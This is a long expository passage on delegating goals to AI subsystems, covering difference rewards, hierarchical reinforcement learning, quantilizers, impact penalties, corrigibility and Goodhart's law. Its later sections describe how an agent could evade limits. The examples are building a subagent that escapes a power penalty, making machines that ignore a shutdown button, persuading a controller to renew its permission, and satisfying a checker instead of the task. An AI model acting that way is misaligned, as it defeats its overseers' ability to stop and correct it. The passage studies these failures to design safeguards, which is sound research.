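Rovers are a harder case. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, simulated 30 rovers that observed points of interest on a plane. Only the closest observation of each point counted, so a rover could not tell whether its observation counted without knowing where all the other rovers were. The shared total is easier to supply because someone can compute it once and broadcast it to every rover.

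Agogino and Tumer therefore tried a difference reward in which each rover counted only the rovers within 10 units of it, an area less than 3% of the plane. This reward is not fully factored, because a rover can get credit for a point that a rover outside that range observed better. It still did better than the exact version when the points stayed in the same places, because it was easier to learn from. When the points moved in every episode, it did somewhat worse than the exact version but far better than the shared total. In that setting, rovers that got credit for whatever they observed became worse with training.

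The right compromise between a factored reward and a learnable one thus depends on the task. Agogino and Tumer suggest checking a reward before using it, by sampling situations and counting how often a change in one rover's state moves its reward and *G* in the same direction. In their tests, this check took one or two orders of magnitude less time than training the rovers.

In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (2016), Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues assumed that each rover has access only to its own state, its own action and a broadcast value of *G*. The rover learns to predict *G* from these, then subtracts its prediction for a default action from the broadcast value. A team of 10 rovers achieved 88% of the performance of the exact difference reward and did 23% better than with the shared total. A team of 100 achieved 79% of the exact reward's performance and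 did 49% better than with the shared total.

These are large gains for one broadcast number per step, but their source is unclear. As Colby and colleagues write the formula, the subtracted prediction does not depend on the other rovers' current actions, so it cannot cancel the noise they add to the reward, as a true difference reward does. The predictions also became less accurate as the team grew, correctly indicating whether a random move would help the system in 94% of situations with 10 rovers and 78% with 100.

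### Computing the difference by replay

Often the designer can avoid the problem by training the subsystems in a simulator, where all the information is available, and then deploying them to act on their own observations. In Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator, for example, eight firefighting agents, a mixture of hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, try to contain a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. Each observes the part of the map around itself and a coarse summary of the whole fire, but not its teammates' positions. The simulator can return to any moment and rerun it, so it computes an agent's difference reward by replaying one step without that agent's water drop or firebreak and counting how much more burns.

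Fire spreads partly by chance, so both versions of the step have to use the same random numbers. In a test under an earlier set of rules, Moghaddasi used different random numbers for the two versions. The variance of the reward became 934 times larger, and in 47% of cases the agent's firefighting appeared to make the fire worse, which is impossible under the simulator's rules.

Moghaddasi trained teams eight times with each reward. Teams trained with the shared reward ended with a burn score of 26.6%, where lower is better. Rewarding each agent for treating cells at or near the fire reduced the score to 24.7%, and the difference reward reduced it to 20.9%. The difference reward produced a lower score than each of the other two in all eight paired comparisons.

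Many systems have no simulator that can return to an earlier state. Since 2018, a common substitute has been counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which trains a *critic*, a program that predicts the team's total reward for each action an agent might have taken. The agent's credit is the prediction for its actual action minus the average prediction over its alternatives. Castellini, Devlin, Oliehoek and Savani (2020) argued that a team with a known reward function should compute the difference directly, because such a critic is difficult to learn.

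Moghaddasi's results support them. Teams trained with a critic like COMA's scored 27.0%, no better than teams trained with the shared reward. The critics' predictions explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's results, which is the usual test of a critic. But Moghaddasi replayed each possible action to the end of the fire and found that the credit the critics assigned was 9 to 42 times too large. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions in almost the same order for a hand crew as for an aircraft. Luck and teammates account for most of the variation in a team's results, so a critic can predict those results well and still estimate one agent's contribution badly.

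In half of the runs with a learned critic, the agents stopped learning, and removing the setting responsible did not help. These results come from a single preprint about one simulator and one learning algorithm. Its difference reward also counts only effects one step ahead, so an agent gets no reward for a firebreak that stops the fire ten steps later.

Other researchers have begun to apply the same idea to teams of language models, whose earlier conversation is easy to restore exactly. For example, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with what it would have been without one of the agents.

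### Goals set from above

Under a difference reward, every subsystem works toward the same long-term objective. A controller can instead give a subsystem a series of short-term goals and reward it for reaching them, much as Perseverance's planners set waypoints. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, the controller is itself a learning program. Researchers usually call it the manager and the subsystem the worker.

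Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed an early version in 1992 under the name *feudal reinforcement learning*. Their hierarchy can have many levels, and each manager sets tasks for the managers below it, which act as its workers. The hierarchy follows two rules. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards a worker for completing its task, whether or not this helps the manager reach its own goal. A worker that fails at its task gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve the manager's goal. Under *information hiding*, a manager receives only as much detail about the world as it needs to choose tasks, and a worker has no access to its manager's goal.

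Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a maze that they divided into successively smaller squares, with a manager for each square. The hierarchy of managers explored more efficiently than a single learner and built a fuller map of the maze.

Reward hiding makes the worker's reward very learnable by basing it only on whether the worker did as it was told. In exchange, it deliberately lets that reward diverge from the system objective, so the reward is not factored. A rover trained this way would earn full reward for reaching a barren waypoint and none for stopping at a fossil on the way. The worker's efforts serve the system objective only if the manager picks good goals, so the manager becomes responsible for keeping the two aligned.

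In 2017 Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind adapted the idea to neural networks in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The manager sets a direction for the worker over a ten-step horizon, in an abstract space that the system has learned for representing its situation. The more closely the worker's movement through that space follows the direction, the greater its reward. They relaxed reward hiding by also giving the worker part of the task reward, so it still has some incentive to act usefully when its goal is badly chosen. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are rare, the system learned to clear the first room in fewer than 200 rounds of training, while an ordinary network needed more than 300.

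### Why old goals need new labels

Nachum and colleagues took a more literal approach in 2018 with HIRO, a system they described in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Every ten steps or so, the manager asks for a particular change in the worker's physical state, such as a move of 5 metres to the east. If the worker is in state *s*, the goal is *g* and the worker's next state is *s*′, its reward is

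−‖*s* + *g* − *s*′‖

which is the distance by which it has missed the target. Between the manager's decisions, the system adjusts *g* at each step so that the target stays in the same place.

HIRO reuses records of past experience to learn from fewer trials, but these records can mislead the manager as the worker improves. Early in training, the manager might set a goal of 5 metres and the worker might move only 1. The record then shows that a 5-metre goal moves the worker 1 metre and earns a certain reward. After more training, the worker moves the full 5 metres when given that goal, so the record is no longer accurate. Operators would have the same problem if they used drives from before a software update to predict how a rover responds to waypoints.

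HIRO corrects the record by changing the goal in it. It keeps the worker's actions and the reward that followed, and looks for the goal that would make today's worker most likely to take those same actions. In the example, that goal would be about 1 metre. The record then pairs a goal of 1 metre with a movement of 1 metre, which matches how today's worker behaves. The search is approximate because HIRO compares only ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually took place, and eight random variations on that change. The record remains inaccurate if no goal would make today's worker act as the old one did.

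Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. After 10 million steps of training, the robot found its way through a maze in 99% of trials, pushed a block out of its path in 92%, and pushed a block into a gap and crossed over it in 66%. Goals in a learned abstract space, like those of FeUdal Networks, led to much worse results on these tasks than goals in physical terms.

### The cost of compressed goals

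Physical goals become unwieldy when a worker's state is something like a camera image with thousands of pixels. The manager then has to use a shorter description, which may not be able to express some useful requests. Later in 2018, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* a limit on how much this can reduce performance.

In the simplest case, the manager sends a new goal at every step. For each action that would be possible without the hierarchy, find the goal that makes the worker's behaviour most similar in its effects. Let *ε* be the largest mismatch that remains in any state, measured as the greatest difference in the probability of any event at the next step. If the reward at each step depends only on the state and lies between −*R* and *R*, and each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, then the best manager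 using the compressed goals loses at most

2*γεR*/(1 − *γ*)²

compared with the best possible behaviour. To see why, note that a mismatch of *ε* can put the system in a worse state with an extra probability of at most *ε*. The best and worst possible futures differ in total reward by at most 2*R*/(1 − *γ*), so one mismatch loses at most *γε* times that amount. The mismatch can recur at every step, and adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − *γ* once more.

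With *γ* = 0.99 and *R* = 1, the best and worst possible totals differ by 200. A mismatch of 0.001 then loses at most 19.8, or about a tenth of the range. A mismatch of 0.01 could lose up to 198, nearly the whole range, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Actual losses may be far smaller, since the formula covers the worst case, in which every mismatch does as much damage as possible. Still, it shows how small errors in describing goals can build up over a long task.

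The theorem also shows when goals can be compressed without loss. A worker that can only move in four directions needs four different goals, or 2 bits, however detailed its camera images are. The manager must be able to request every useful behaviour, but it does not have to describe everything the worker sees. If a goal stays in force for ten steps, the manager may need to distinguish as many as 4^10 sequences of moves, which takes 20 bits. Sending a 2-bit goal at each of the ten steps would also take 20 bits, so sending goals less often saves data only if the worker can choose some of the moves itself.

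Nachum and colleagues assume a worker that does its best to reach whatever goal it receives, so the loss they bound is a coordination loss. Their bound does not apply to a worker whose learned objective differs from its reward.

They also used the theorem to design a method for learning compressed goals. In one test, a simulated robot walked along a bent corridor, and the system observed it only through overhead images. Nobody programmed the system to treat position as important, but the two numbers it learned to use as goals corresponded closely to the robot's floor coordinates.

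## Limiting a delegated goal in scope, time and effort

The workers in these hierarchies try to get as close as they can to the goal the manager sets. This is harmless for a simulated robot in a maze, which has few ways to overdo it. A more capable subsystem could pursue even a small goal to extremes, so designers have looked for ways to give it a *bounded goal*, one with explicit limits on scope, duration, resources, effort or side effects.

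### Why filling one cauldron can take unlimited effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, explained the problem with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a transcript of Yudkowsky's talk, describes a robot that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and that chooses the actions with the highest expected score. A flood does not lower this score, because the score depends only on whether the cauldron is full.

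The robot also has no reason to stop. It can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera or memory might be faulty. If it is 99% sure and another bucket would make it 99.9% sure, that bucket raises the expected score by 0.009. The next might raise it by 0.0009, and the one after that by even less, but the gain never reaches zero and the score includes no penalty for pouring.

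A subsystem can still put too much effort into a goal that has a deadline. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article from a website about AI alignment, describes a broom that has until 1 pm to fill a cauldron to at least 90%. The broom still does best by pouring as much water as it can before 1 pm. It also does better by making more brooms, in case something happens to the first one. It doesn't need an instinct to survive or reproduce to do this, because extra brooms make a full cauldron slightly more likely.

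People seldom behave this way, partly because they have other things to do with their time. A designer could imitate this by penalizing the broom for effort. With a penalty of 0.001 per bucket, the broom would pour the bucket that gains 0.009 and skip the one that gains 0.0009. But the designer has to think of everything that should be penalized, and a broom penalized only for buckets might divert a river instead.

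This problem arises in a system that searches widely for the plan with the highest expected score, and it gets worse as the system becomes able to find more plans. A simple machine with a stopping rule, such as a valve that closes when a float rises, does not have this problem.

### Task-directed agents

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked how to build an AI system that could paint all cars pink without turning everything it could ever reach into pink cars. He had in mind a very capable system that carries out short-term goals chosen by its users and leaves long-term planning to them. Arbital defines a *task* as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a limited region of space, for a limited time, with limited effort.

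Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a task-directed system might be safer than one that pursues long-term goals by itself. It can ask its users questions before and during a task. It needs only enough power for that task. Its users have less to explain, since "cure cancer without killing the patients" is hard to specify but probably easier than everything people value. The article describes this improvement as at most a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". But because the system does what its users ask, they can misuse it for as long as they have it.

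In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that this arrangement gains much safety. He argued that the system will soon become impractical if people have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. He proposed instead a system that predicts which instruction a person would give and acts on the prediction, contacting the person only occasionally. He expected most prediction errors to be harmless, because even a weak model of people can predict that they would not give an order that gets them killed. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people's judgements well enough is much harder than making a burrito with few side effects and reporting the large ones for approval.

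Limited communication strengthens Christiano's objection. A subsystem that cannot reach its users has to guess their answer or do without one, so its ability to ask questions offers no protection during an outage. The limits on its goal then have to work without further messages.

### Satisficing thresholds

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that is good enough. The cauldron score already has a maximum of 1, but the expected score never quite reaches it, so a maximising broom can always try to raise it further. The threshold for "good enough" therefore has to apply to the expected score. In Arbital's version, the broom may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, and once it has found one, it gains nothing by looking for a better one.

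But the threshold permits extreme plans as well as moderate ones. Flooding the workshop also has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, and so does filling it by noon and destroying the world after 1 pm. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the broom will find first. It also doesn't constrain the broom's inner workings, and Arbital warns that a part of the program that tries to save memory "as far as possible" would bring the original problem back.

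The designer can also make matters worse by setting the threshold too high. If every ordinary method works 90% of the time, a 95% threshold rules them all out and leaves only unusual ones.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that makes extreme plans unlikely, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a distribution of plans that the designer trusts, such as the trades that competent people make. It ranks those plans by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

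With *q* = 0.01, the system picks from the best 1% of plans. Each of those becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. Since no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, any cost that the profit figure leaves out is also limited:

expected cost ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

Suppose one human trading plan in a million causes a crash, and each crash does damage of 1 million. The average damage is then 1 per plan. Even if all the plans that cause crashes are among the most profitable, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks one of them at most once in 10,000 times, so its average damage is at most 100. If a plan that causes a crash were the most profitable, a maximiser would pick it every time, and its average damage would be 1 million.

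A smaller *q* brings more profit and more risk. If the profits of human plans follow a normal distribution, the exchange looks like this:

| Fraction *q* | Average profit, in standard deviations above the human average | Most that expected damage can multiply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.001 less than doubles the profit but lets the expected damage grow 100-fold. A quantilizer therefore suits jobs where doing somewhat better than a good human is enough. It cannot find a plan that no human would try, because such a plan has zero probability in the trusted distribution.

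Choosing among 100 plans takes about 6.6 bits, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser that is allowed to choose only 6.6 bits of its plan. The trusted distribution determines the rest, so safety depends on that distribution. If its only profitable plans are harmful, ranking plans by profit will pick out the harmful ones.

The bound also weakens over a long task, because a system that quantilizes each of ten successive choices could make some sequence 100^10 times as likely as people would. A designer can avoid this by applying *q* once to whole sequences, though there are far more sequences than single choices. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions and gives an algorithm that finds a suitable policy in polynomial time, under a simplifying assumption about the costs.

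### Penalties on side effects

Another approach penalizes any change that the task does not require. The designer then has to define what counts as a change, and Yudkowsky's talk describes some attempts that fail. One is to count how many things an action disturbs, which works until the system learns about gravity. A person who moves a hand accelerates the Moon by roughly 10^−30 metres per second squared, so every action disturbs everything and gets the same penalty.

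A better measure would compare how far things move with how far they would have moved if the system had done nothing. Yudkowsky gives three ways this could still go wrong. A system that cures a patient's cancer might make sure the patient dies anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged. It might rearrange the atmosphere as it likes, because weather is chaotic and the air would have ended up somewhere different after any action. Or it might hide its work, so people carry on as if it had done nothing.

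Later proposals measure the system's power instead. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises an action for changing how well the system could achieve various other goals. A system that seizes a power station becomes better able to do almost anything, so it receives a large penalty even if the designer never considered power stations.

### Budgets

A controller can also limit a subsystem's resources, such as money, energy, computing time or access to other machines. This kind of limit does not depend on the subsystem's cooperation. For example, a bank can refuse a payment over the limit whatever goal the subsystem is pursuing.

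In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky points out that a task-directed system may need only limited material and cognitive powers. He sees two obstacles to limiting these powers. More power helps with almost any goal, so designers would have to remove the incentive to seek it from many parts of the system. A particular skill is also hard to withhold, because a system can often work it out from more general ones.

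Budgets limit harm best when harm grows with the resources used. A rover with an hour's battery charge cannot go far in the wrong direction, but a program can delete an archive with almost no computing time. Permissions have to restrict actions like that, and whoever writes the permissions needs to know which actions are dangerous.

Budgets also need a rule for how agents pass them on. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 may create ten helpers and give each a budget of 100. The helpers can then spend 1,000 in total, and if each may create ten more helpers in the same way, those can spend 10,000. The total stays at 100 only if whatever an agent gives a helper is deducted from the agent's own budget.

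### Evading a limit by creating another agent

The same difficulty affects limits that a designer writes into an agent's goal, because the agent can create or instruct a second agent whose goal lacks them. For example, a satisficing broom might build a maximising one, since that plan also has a 95% chance of filling the cauldron.

Stuart Armstrong showed in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* how this can defeat a penalty on gaining power. His example is a robot on a grid that receives a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. A red button serves only to measure power. The robot receives a penalty if an action changes how quickly it could get to the red button, compared with doing nothing for that turn.

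The robot assembles a second robot from parts beside it and programs the new robot to do nothing for two turns, then pursue the first robot's goal. During assembly, the first robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so it incurs no penalty. From then on, the first robot does nothing, so there is no difference to penalise, while the second robot acts without limit.

Armstrong then compares each situation with the starting position and penalises only gains in power. The first robot starts eight steps from the red button and is penalised for getting closer, so its only unpenalised route to the blue button takes 28 turns. A second robot could go straight there in 9 turns, passing the red button, without incurring a penalty, because the penalty depends only on what the first robot could do. If each turn of delay reduces the reward by 10%, the long route is worth 0.05 and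 the short one 0.39. The first robot therefore gets more reward by creating the second, as long as doing so takes fewer than 19 turns.

This works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, it could get the button pressed sooner, and it would be penalized for that extra power. The penalty therefore gives the first robot a reason to build a robot it cannot command. A penalty on losing power works much better, because the first robot then has to keep any helper obedient.

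The second robot is one example of Armstrong's general point that an agent can reduce the penalty by restricting its own future choices. A robot that disables its ability to turn towards the red button can walk past the button, because it never becomes able to press it.

One possible reply is to predict an action's effects many turns ahead, so that the penalty for creating the second robot includes the effects of whatever that robot does later, even if the first robot does nothing more. Armstrong, in comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, objected that the proposed penalty would require a general way to recognise a created agent, which he thought might be impossible. His critic answered that the designer only needs to recognise the starting state. Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. The second robot must cause a larger penalty than the first robot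 would incur alone.

Another reply is to penalise an agent for becoming better at its own goal, so that it has less reason to seek power. This removes some of the loopholes, but a second robot that holds back the first at the right moment can still distort the comparison with doing nothing. Armstrong's examples use small grids, but he argues that the mathematics is general. A realistic penalty would be harder to evade because it would measure many abilities at once, though a capable agent would also have many more ways to try to evade it.

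Quantilization handles created agents better, because any harm they do counts as harm from the plan that created them. If competent people seldom leave powerful programs running unattended, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will do so at most 100 times as often as they do.

### Shutdown commands that created agents must also obey

A controller may want a way to stop the subsystem in case the other limits fail. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its normal goal until someone presses the button, and then shut down. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and it should create only agents that also obey shutdown commands. Nayebi (2026) keeps the same requirements and calls the one about created agents "corrigible progeny".

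The best-known attempt to meet them is *utility indifference*. Let *U*ₙ be the agent's normal score and *U*ₛ a score for shutting down properly. The agent receives *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ + *f* if somebody does, where

*f* = expected *U*ₙ without a press − expected *U*ₛ with a press

The correction *f* makes the two cases equally good, so the agent gains nothing by protecting the button or pressing it at random.

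Soares and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to pass the shutdown behaviour on. In their example, the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the button takes a little extra work, so *U*ₙ is 99 with this feature and 100 without it. Once somebody presses the button, *U*ₛ is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they carry on.

| Plan | *U*ₙ | *U*ₛ | Correction *f* | Score if pressed |
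| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines obey the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses machines that ignore the button because, in effect, it plans as though nobody will ever press it. The correction fully offsets the agent's loss from a bad shutdown, however large, so any saving from using these machines is enough to make it choose them.

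The agent can even gain by arranging for the button to be pressed. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the agent then scores 10. The correction also gives it 10 when the button is pressed, so its expected score rises to 10.

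A newer version, *causal indifference*, still gives the agent no reason to influence the button, but lets it prepare for a press. If the agent in the building example used no correction and gave a press a fixed probability of 10%, it would expect 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 from the obedient machines and 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 from the others, so it would choose the obedient ones.

A remaining question is how much work the agent should do to make sure its creations obey. Soares and colleagues reject "at all costs" because, as in the cauldron problem, the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They also doubt that penalising the creation of disobedient agents would be enough, since a capable agent could look for something harmful that falls outside the designer's definition.

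### What to do when the controller goes silent

A shutdown button is useful only if its signal arrives, so a designer has to decide beforehand what a subsystem will do when no signal comes. Stopping is not always safe. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should halt all its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or spend days taking the building apart.

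Spacecraft have a *safe mode* for serious faults. The craft typically turns off whatever it does not need, points its solar panels at the Sun, tries to keep an antenna towards Earth and waits for instructions. Drones often have a *lost-link procedure*, such as flying home or circling at an agreed place. A drone needs such a procedure because it cannot simply stop in mid-air, and the procedure also lets people predict where it will be while they cannot contact it.

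For a spacecraft, silence from Earth is often normal and no reason to stop work. But it may also mean that something is wrong with the link, so engineers give some craft a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the software tries a backup receiver. A scheduled action can also restore contact. In July 2023, operators accidentally sent Voyager 2 a command that pointed its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. They regained contact in August with a high-power signal. Without that signal, contact would have resumed in October, because the craft is programmed to reset its orientation several times a year.

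These procedures mostly address coordination loss. If the subsystem's goal may also have diverged from the system objective, the controller needs a way to withdraw permission when no message can get through.

### Authority that expires unless renewed

A controller can limit a delegated goal in time by granting permission for a fixed period and renewing it regularly. To withdraw permission, the controller stops renewing it. If the period is short, a missed renewal may stop a subsystem that was doing nothing wrong, while a long period lets the subsystem act for longer after the controller decides to withdraw permission.

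In an illustrative model, the controller renews permission continuously until contact fails. Outage durations are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, so the chance that an outage lasts longer than *T* hours is e^(−*T*).

| Permission expires after | Outages in which the subsystem stops needlessly | Longest it can act after approval ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 37% | 1 hour |
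| 3 hours | 5% | 3 hours |
| 6 hours | 0.25% | 6 hours |
| 9 hours | 0.01% | 9 hours |

Raising the time limit from three hours to six makes needless stops 20 times rarer but doubles the longest time the subsystem can act without approval. The extra time hardly matters in ordinary outages, because contact usually returns before the limit and the controller can then order a stop. If approval ends just as contact fails, the subsystem continues for an average of 0.95 hours with a three-hour limit and just under 1 hour with a six-hour limit. The full three extra hours matter when contact never returns, perhaps because the receiver has failed or somebody is blocking the signal.

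The best limit depends on how often that happens. Let a needless stop do as much harm as *s* hours of unapproved action, and let there be *w* permanent losses of contact, with approval withdrawn, for every ordinary outage. For outages that average one hour, the expected harm per outage is about *s*·e^(−*T*) + *wT*, which is lowest at

*T* = ln(*s*/*w*)

With *s* = 10 and *w* = 0.01, the best limit is 6.9 hours. If unapproved action became ten times as harmful, *s* would fall to 1 and the limit to 4.6 hours. If *s* is no larger than *w*, the subsystem should stop as soon as it loses contact.

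The exponential assumption may make long limits look better than they are. If the chance of an outage outlasting the limit fell only with the square of the limit, doubling the limit would make needless stops 4 times rarer instead of 20. Some outages are also predictable. A fixed six-hour limit would be useless for a rover when the Sun is about to block the link for three weeks, so its controller would have to extend the limit in advance and probably also narrow the permitted actions.

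An agent's expiry date, like its budget, also has to limit the helpers it creates, so a helper's permission has to end no later than its creator's. Otherwise, an agent with a three-hour permission could give a helper a new three hours just before its own ran out, the helper could do the same, and the chain could continue indefinitely.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose enforcing such limits from outside, using digital credentials that tie each AI agent to a responsible person. The credentials are meant to prevent an agent from using a permission it does not have, exceeding its budget or acting after its time is up. They prove a theorem about enforcing the time limit, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. Their scheme covers registration, delegation and transactions, so it offers no protection where nobody checks an agent's credentials. The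 proof also does not show how agents behave under such limits in practice.

*Bounded AI might be viable* argues more broadly for systems whose effects people can reliably predict within a limited domain. It suggests that a workable example that sacrificed little short-term profit could weaken the race to build unbounded systems.

Cryptography can stop an agent from forging a renewal of its permission, but not from persuading its controller to grant one. An agent that maximises its score would have a reason to try persuasion whenever its permission was about to expire and the cauldron was probably but not certainly full.

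## How a subsystem's objectives come to differ from the system's

Budgets, penalties and expiry dates limit the harm a subsystem can do after its goal has diverged from the system objective. A separate question is why the goal diverges at all, given that people built the subsystem and wrote its instructions. Often this happens without anyone making an obvious mistake.

### Losing the reason for the task

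Dividing a task into parts can separate each part from its context. In MIRI's article on subsystem alignment, Demski and Garrabrant describe a house-building agent that creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to build better stairs. The sub-agent might make the stairs so wide that they leave no room for a bedroom, or use up timber needed for the roof.

Giving a subsystem the whole goal would keep its objectives from differing from the system's, but it would defeat the purpose of dividing the task. A stair-builder that had to consider the plumbing and the family's plans before cutting each step would duplicate the house-builder's work. Demski and Garrabrant therefore want subgoals that "point back" to the main goal, so that the sub-agent pursues stair-building only as part of building the house, but they do not know how to write such a subgoal in general.

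Delegating a goal is even harder when the larger system can reward only what it observes. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a controller that does not pass on the whole goal can get a subsystem to do a task rather than merely persuade the rest of the system that it is doing it. For example, if an inspector judges a staircase from a photograph, a builder may score as well with painted cardboard as with oak.

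*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in machine learning, where two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. Suppose an AI system learns to label computer code as correct or faulty, and a person checks its labels. If the person can spot every fault in the training examples, "give the true label" and "give the label the checker will accept" lead to the same labels. The two goals lead to different labels when the faults are too subtle for the checker to spot, which is where people most need the system's help.

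### Goodhart's law

The photograph of the stairs is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the controller wants. Proxies tend to become less reliable when a subsystem tries to score well on them. This is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control something.

Suppose scientists notice that bright rocks are often the most interesting, and reward a rover for finding bright ones. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy such as brightness can fail.

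| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck | The brightest rock is less interesting than its brightness suggests |
| Extremal | The pattern does not hold for extreme cases | The brightest object in the landscape is the rover's discarded heat shield |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise what it stands for | The rover polishes dull rocks |
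| Adversarial | Another agent manipulates the proxy | A second rover puts shiny debris on the rocks it wants the first to drill |

The regressional type is the mildest. Suppose each rock's measured value is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. The rock with the highest measurement out of 100 will measure about 3.5 on average, but its true value will average about 1.8. The scientists can correct for this by halving every measurement, and the chosen rock is still far better than a typical one.

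The other types can make the choice worse than a random one, possibly without warning. Demski and Garrabrant argue that these types tend to appear as the subsystem gets better at optimising. A rover that can compare only the ten nearest rocks will probably never find the heat shield, so a proxy that works well in a weak system may fail in a stronger one.

Engineers routinely deal with mild forms of Goodhart's law, often by restricting what a component can do. A program that only chooses which items on a fixed list to show a user has few ways to cause harm, however capable it is. Such restrictions protect less as the subsystem gains discretion, and they don't fix the proxy, which still omits part of the goal.

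### Goals that go out of date

A goal that was right when the controller sent it can also be wrong by the time the subsystem acts on it. Suppose the controller's preferred target moves along a line in random steps, with variance *s* per day. The controller sends the current target every *T* days, and each message takes *d* days to arrive.

When a message arrives, the target has already moved for *d* days. Just before the next one arrives, it has moved for *d* + *T* days. The subsystem's information is therefore *d* + *T*/2 days old on average. The variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time, so the mean squared error is

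*s*(*d* + *T*/2)

With *s* = 1, *T* = 10 and *d* = 2, the error is 7. Sending updates twice as often reduces it to 4.5, while removing the delay reduces it only to 5.

If each update carries a penalty *c*, measured in the same units as a day's squared error, the best interval between updates is √(2*c*/*s*). At *c* = 50 and *s* = 1, that is 10 days. A longer delay increases the error but doesn't change the best interval, because the delay doesn't appear in the formula. If *s*, the rate at which the target's variance grows, quadruples, the best interval halves.

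Steady movement adds a larger error, but the controller can avoid it. If the target also moves by *v* per day in a constant direction, the mean squared error grows by

*v*²(*d*² + *dT* + *T*²/3)

At *v* = 0.5, this adds 14.3, for a total of 21.3. The controller can bring the total back to 7 by sending the target's speed and direction along with its position, so that the subsystem can work out where it should be.

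If the subsystem's only goal is to follow its controller, one new message corrects this kind of divergence. But a subsystem that values the old target for its own sake has a reason to ignore the message. Organisations can have a milder version of this problem when a department arranges its work around a strategy and then defends it long after it has stopped serving the company.

### Departments that adopt their own goals

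In the 1940s, the sociologist Philip Selznick studied how officials come to treat part of an organisation's work as the whole of it. James March and Herbert Simon set out his account as a loop in their book *Organizations* (1958). Leaders delegate to specialists, who get better at their work with practice. But the specialists' careers and budgets depend on one department, so the departments' interests diverge. The departments come into conflict, and officials start to make decisions that strengthen their own department. Results fall short of the organisation's goals, and the leaders respond by delegating more.

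Selznick's main case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal body that Congress created in 1933 to develop a river basin. The authority left its farm programme largely to the region's agricultural colleges. Officials who worked with the colleges came to defend the colleges' interests, even against other federal agencies.

March and Simon thought departments were more likely to adopt their own goals when nobody could measure progress towards the organization's overall goal. For example, a maintenance team can count breakdowns every week, but it can hardly measure its effect on the company's long-term prosperity.

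Simon and DeWitt Dearborn also looked for evidence that managers' departments affect what they notice. In a study published in 1958, they gave 23 executives the same description of a steel company and asked for its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives mentioned sales, compared with five of the other 17.

Later studies cast doubt on this result. Walsh tested the idea again in *Selectivity and selective perception*, with more detailed measures of managers' work histories and beliefs, and did not find the narrow thinking earlier researchers had expected. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found that executives' experience had no effect on which changes they noticed in their organisations' surroundings. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*,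 concluded that Walsh's results conflicted with Dearborn and Simon's because the studies used different procedures. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when researchers encouraged them to name more.

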